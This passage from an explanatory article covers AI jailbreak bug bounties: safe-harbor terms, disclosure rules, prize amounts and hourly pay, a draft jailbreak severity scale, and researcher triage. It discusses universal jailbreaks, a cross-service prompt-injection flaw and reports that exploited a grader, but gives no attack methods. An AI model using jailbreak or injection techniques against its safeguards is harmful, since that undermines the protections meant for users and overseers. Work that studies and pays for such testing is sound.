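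Companies adopt the safe harbor voluntarily, and it covers only AI systems they own or control. If the online shop adopts it and runs a customer service chatbot on an AI developer's model, the shop has promised not to sue a researcher who jailbreaks the chatbot, but the developer has not. If the developer objected, the researcher would have to rely on the shop's commitment to help with claims from third parties.

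Prompt injection raises the same difficulty because it can involve several companies' systems at once. OpenAI tells researchers who test connections between its agents and outside tools to follow the terms of service of any third parties involved. A researcher studying a flaw like Inception would have this protection on all eight services only if every company behind them adopted the safe harbor.

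Reporting a flaw to every AI company it affects also takes work. The disclosure policy that Anthropic closed in May asked researchers to send each company a separate report. The rules that replaced it don't, though researchers may still report similar flaws elsewhere. Longpre and Appel, who want a central body to pass reports along, would probably regret the change.

### Anthropic's own promise

Anthropic includes its own safe harbor in the May 2026 rules, promising not to take legal action against people who make a good-faith effort to find and disclose vulnerabilities in line with its policy. The same policy puts jailbreaks out of scope, so it's unclear whether someone who tests for them is protected. Anthropic invites people to email it about jailbreaks, and it would be strange for the company to sue someone for doing so, but a careful researcher would want written assurance of protection.

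Anthropic also reserves the right to decide, "in our sole determination", whether someone acted in good faith. HackerOne advises against this. It recommends that the company and the researcher try to agree, and turn to common best practices if they can't. It also warns companies not to withdraw protection because of a later disagreement. Anthropic reduces the risk to researchers by saying that it will generally presume good faith when people follow its rules, and that old reports remain under the policy in force when it received them.

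Anthropic's rules also require a researcher to wait for its written confirmation before telling the public or any third party about a vulnerability. Anthropic says it supports publication and only wants to coordinate the timing, but the rules set no date after which a researcher may publish without its approval.

### Who has adopted HackerOne's version?

It is unclear whether Anthropic has adopted the AI safe harbor. HackerOne's record of the May 2026 bounty rules leaves the field for it empty, but the fields for HackerOne's older safe harbor for security research and for payment within a month are empty too, so the blank is not evidence that Anthropic refused. The record for the disclosure program that Anthropic closed that day marks the older safe harbor as adopted and leaves the AI field empty. Anthropic may have adopted the AI version since. CyberScoop asked Anthropic and OpenAI for comment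 when HackerOne announced the AI safe harbor, and neither had responded by publication.

HackerOne does not name any company that has adopted the AI version of the safe harbor in its announcement or guidance. In the guidance, it lists General Motors and the UK Ministry of Defence among organizations that offer researchers a safe harbor, but only as examples of the general practice. A company that adopts the AI version gets a badge on its HackerOne program page, so researchers can check one program at a time.

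HackerOne turns on the older safe harbor by default for every new program, and a customer who doesn't want it has to ask to have it removed. Customers have to turn on the AI version themselves by selecting "Yes" in the settings. HackerOne recommends doing so, but could probably get more companies to protect AI researchers by making the AI version a default too.

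## What do AI bounties pay, and how is a jailbreak priced?

Legal protection makes it safer to test an AI system, but a researcher can still spend weeks looking for jailbreaks and earn nothing. Most of the reward money is for universal jailbreaks. The top reward was $15,000 in Anthropic's 2024 program, and OpenAI now offers $50,000.

### The top rewards

By May 2025, Anthropic had raised its top reward to $25,000. OpenAI matched that amount in its private campaigns on biological risks. For ChatGPT Agent, it offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak and $10,000 to the first team that got answers to all ten questions using several prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) had the same two prizes, plus possible smaller awards for partial success. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) had only five questions and listed no prize for using several prompts. In July 2026,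 OpenAI (2026) turned that campaign into an ongoing private program and doubled the top reward. Accepted applicants sign a nondisclosure agreement.

| Program | Top reward | Reward for less than a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, August 2024 | $15,000 | Yes, depending on the number of questions answered |
| Anthropic, February 2025 | $20,000, first only | $10,000 to the first to pass all eight levels |
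| Anthropic, May 2025 | $25,000 | Not announced |
| OpenAI, August 2025 | $25,000, first only | $10,000 to the first team using several prompts; smaller awards at OpenAI's discretion |
| OpenAI, April 2026 | $25,000, first only | At OpenAI's discretion |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | $50,000 | At OpenAI's discretion |

These rewards are for different tasks. In the 2025 and April 2026 campaigns, OpenAI wanted one prompt that would get every question answered from a clean chat. Anthropic wants one strategy, so the prompt can change slightly between questions. A single prompt is harder to find than a strategy, but five questions are easier than ten, so you can't tell from the amounts alone which program pays better for the work.

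Anthropic's public security bounty, which excludes jailbreaks, reportedly pays up to $10,000. The only amount in Anthropic's written rules is $100, for reports that lead the company to describe a risk in its documentation and for flaws that another company fixes with Anthropic's help. If the reported maximum is right, someone who finds a serious flaw in Anthropic's own systems could earn less than half of what the company has offered for a universal jailbreak.

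### What the February 2025 demo paid per hour

Anthropic paid $55,000 for about 3,700 hours of work in the demo, or roughly $15 an hour. But all of it went to the four winning entries, and Anthropic offered no prize during the first two days.

The advertised prizes came to $30,000. Anthropic added money for Hunter Senft-Grupp and Andres Aldana, who had passed all eight levels without winning either prize. If the other two winners got the advertised amounts, Senft-Grupp and Aldana shared $25,000, an average of $12,500 each. That is more than the $10,000 for Valen Tagliabue, the first to pass all eight levels. Adding the money was generous, but competitors could not have counted on it.

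Under the advertised rules, a contestant had to weigh the prize against the chance of being first. Suppose a researcher values an hour at $50 and expects to need 27 hours, the average reported by people who found universal jailbreaks in a later Anthropic program. The attempt costs $1,350 in time, so a $20,000 prize justifies it only if the chance of winning is at least 7 percent. A strong jailbreaker might reasonably expect those odds, but most people in a field of hundreds could not. A winner-takes-all prize therefore encourages a few experts to work hard and gives everyone else a reason to quit early, unless they compete for fun or reputation.

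Promising $20,000 for only the first universal jailbreak also leaves the finder of a second with no prize, even if it exploits a different weakness and would be useful to Anthropic. This probably did little harm in the demo because all four winners finished in the last two days. In a program that runs for months, an early winner could cause most people to lose interest.

Partial results can also go unreported. The two people who passed seven levels but not the eighth had no financial reason to write up their methods and good reason to hide them from rivals. Anthropic lost little because it hosted the demo and could study the submissions itself. A company that relies on researchers to send in reports would not see those methods.

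A larger prize helps less than it seems to if better filters also make jailbreaks take longer to find. If finding a universal jailbreak took as many combined hours as it did in the demo, OpenAI's $50,000 prize would pay less than $14 an hour.

### Paying for partial success

Although Anthropic advertised the 2024 program as a search for universal jailbreaks, it also paid for jailbreaks that weren't universal. It based each payment on how many of the ten questions the report answered in at least half the full detail. Anthropic paid $95,000 in total, though nobody answered all ten.

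Almost $3,000 of that was for surveys about working hours, at $50 per response. The remaining $92,000 or so comes to about $20 an hour, based on Anthropic's central estimate of the time spent. The true figure could be from about $12 to $28, so the program may or may not have paid better than the demo. The program did give people a reason to report a method that worked on four questions.

The drawback is that researchers can earn money from the easy parts. More than 30 reports answered the easiest question, while only four answered the hardest. An answer with half the detail earned the same reward as a complete one. Anthropic acknowledges that participants might have found more powerful attacks with a stronger incentive. The payment rule also helps explain why so many of the highest-scoring reports exploited the grader.

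Discretionary awards let OpenAI avoid paying automatically for weak results, but a researcher can't estimate what getting answers to seven of ten questions will earn. Publishing a modest price for seven answers and a much larger one for all ten would solve that problem and still give researchers a reason to continue after a partial success.

### Anthropic's draft severity scale

Bounties for ordinary software often have a price for each level of severity. On its public program, GitHub (2026) pays $250 for a low-severity flaw, $2,000 for a medium one, $5,000 for a high one and $10,000 for a critical one. The security industry has a common system for scoring such flaws but no equivalent for jailbreaks, so most programs pay for universal jailbreaks.

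In July 2026, Anthropic published a draft of Cyber Jailbreak Severity, a scale for jailbreaks that help with hacking. It is developing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. A reviewer scores each jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | What earns a high score | What earns a low score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The output greatly speeds up expert attackers | Existing tools can do the same |
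| Breadth | The technique works on many targets or kinds of attack | It works on a single vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponization | It works on the first or second try | It takes skilled prompting and many retries |
| Discoverability | The technique is already public | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret |

The reviewer adds up the scores and converts the total to a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. The company can raise the result but not lower it. For example, it might raise the result if a narrow jailbreak reveals a new critical flaw in widely used software, or if the weakness will take a long time to fix.

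A jailbreak that scores zero for capability gain gets level 0, however broad or easy it is. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw, made public in December 2021, in a common piece of logging software. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell that month would have been serious, assuming no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would get level 0 today because attackers can find the flaw with any vulnerability scanner.

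This rule would probably have put Amazon's Fable 5 finding at or near the bottom of the scale, given Anthropic's tests of weaker models. The scale therefore supports Anthropic's side of an argument it had just had with the US government. Comparing a jailbreak with existing tools still makes sense, but a company scoring attacks on its own model has an interest in finding that other models could do what the jailbroken one did. An outside reviewer would make the score more believable.

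Anthropic's HackerOne program for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 may not pay, since neither of the company's two announcements mentions a reward or connects severity to price. Anthropic proposes to use a severity scale to decide how to respond, and says it will begin deploying preliminary fixes as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe class.

The scale would be a poor way to price jailbreaks anyway, mainly because it includes discoverability. A technique scores zero on that axis if it took a researcher months to find, or if a trusted researcher keeps it confidential. Posting it online would raise the score. That makes sense for measuring urgency, since a public jailbreak is more dangerous, but paying by this score would reward researchers for publishing before they report. Anthropic could price jailbreaks on the other three axes.

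Capability gain would also be an awkward basis for payment, because it can fall while a report is pending. If a rival releases a model with the same ability in the meantime, the finding could drop to level 0. Scoring each finding as of its submission date would prevent this.

### Are researchers earning more?

Sprague says researchers are earning money faster than ever. In her July article, she wrote that they had earned more than $47 million through HackerOne in the first half of 2026, up more than 25 percent from a year earlier. In November, she told Zorz that the increase was 26 percent and that growth had sped up in the third quarter.

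These totals cover all bounties, most of which are unrelated to jailbreaks. The 2024 program and the February 2025 demo together paid $150,000, about a third of one percent of that half-year total. The 222 percent rise in valid AI vulnerability reports doesn't show what AI findings earn either, because it measures only the number of reports.

HackerOne's two figures for the growth in AI programs, a doubling in two years and an earlier rise of 270 percent, are hard to reconcile. Starting from 100 programs, a 270 percent rise would give 370, while doubling would give 200. If the earlier rise happened within the same two years, nearly half of the programs must then have disappeared or dropped AI from their scope. HackerOne probably counted different things or used different periods. Until it explains the difference, neither figure is a good basis for estimating how many reports or how much money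 a typical AI program attracts.

Sprague uses total payouts to argue that human researchers are still in demand: "If AI were pushing researchers aside, payouts would be falling." But total payouts can rise while researchers earn less for each valid report, and the number of reports has grown much faster than payouts. If valid reports rose by 76 percent, the figure she gave McKinsey for all reports, and payouts rose by 26 percent, the average payment per valid report fell by about 28 percent. The estimate is rough because the two periods may not match, some programs pay nothing, and payment can come months after a report.

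A falling average is consistent with Sprague's forecast. She expects companies to pay much more for complex, high-impact flaws and less for simple ones that AI can handle. In a HackerOne survey she mentioned to Zorz, 68 percent of researchers said AI had led them to pursue more complex bugs with higher bounties. Jailbreak programs already pay roughly this way. They offer tens of thousands of dollars for a universal jailbreak and usually nothing for a trick that makes a chatbot swear.

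Two price cuts in 2026 fit the forecast less well. The Internet Bug Bounty, which HackerOne runs, is a crowdfunded program for flaws in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Lyons (2026), in *HackerOne takes an axe to its bug bounty rewards*, reported in The Register that the program had cut its reward for critical flaws by more than 75 percent, from $9,250 to $2,257. Sprague expects critical flaws to become more valuable.

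The cut is weak evidence about AI bounties because a crowdfunded program depends on donations, while Anthropic and OpenAI pay from their own budgets. It does show that a reward can fall for reasons unrelated to the flaw's severity. At least one researcher had reported a flaw months earlier, waited in the program's backlog and then received the reduced rate.

GitHub cut its public rewards in July. A critical flaw now earns $10,000 before any discretionary bonus, down from $20,000 to $30,000 or more, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026). Researchers in GitHub's invitation-only tier get $30,000 or more, so the price now depends on who reports a flaw as well as how serious it is. Unlike the Internet Bug Bounty, GitHub honored the old rates for reports already in its queue.

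### Proven researchers go first

HackerOne's new triage order also depends on who reports a flaw. Sprague defends this by arguing that AI has made plausible-looking reports easy to produce, and that a good finding shouldn't have to wait behind a hundred automated guesses. GitHub goes further and requires a minimum HackerOne "signal", a measure of a researcher's record, for its public program.

Sprague sets conditions for making this fair. Researchers should earn their standing through the quality of their reports, not through seniority or volume. They should be able to see and rebuild that standing, and should not lose it because someone closed a report unfairly. She admits that if HackerOne gets this wrong, it will have "built a faster gate".

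A newcomer whose report waits to be read doesn't necessarily lose the reward. Anthropic, for example, pays for the first report it receives, regardless of when someone reads it. But the newcomer gets paid later and takes longer to build the track record that would shorten the next wait. The reward can also drop in the meantime, as it did at the Internet Bug Bounty.

A flaw in an AI system may disappear while a report waits for triage. Anthropic trained a new filter for Fable 5 within three weeks of the government's order. A jailbreak that worked when a newcomer reported it could fail by the time a triager tries it, so the report would look invalid and the newcomer would lose the reward and some standing. HackerOne could prevent this by having triagers test the model version that was running when the report arrived, if the developer keeps it available.

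A HackerOne record may also be a poor predictor of skill at jailbreaking. For its 2024 program, Anthropic chose people by their available time, experience with AI red teaming and ethical judgment. The group included professors and what Anthropic called "motivated newcomers". A chemist who knows which questions matter for a weapon, or a linguist who is good at disguising those questions, may never have reported a software bug. Sprague wants a crowd because its members think differently, but a queue ordered by past reports puts some of the most unusual members at the back.
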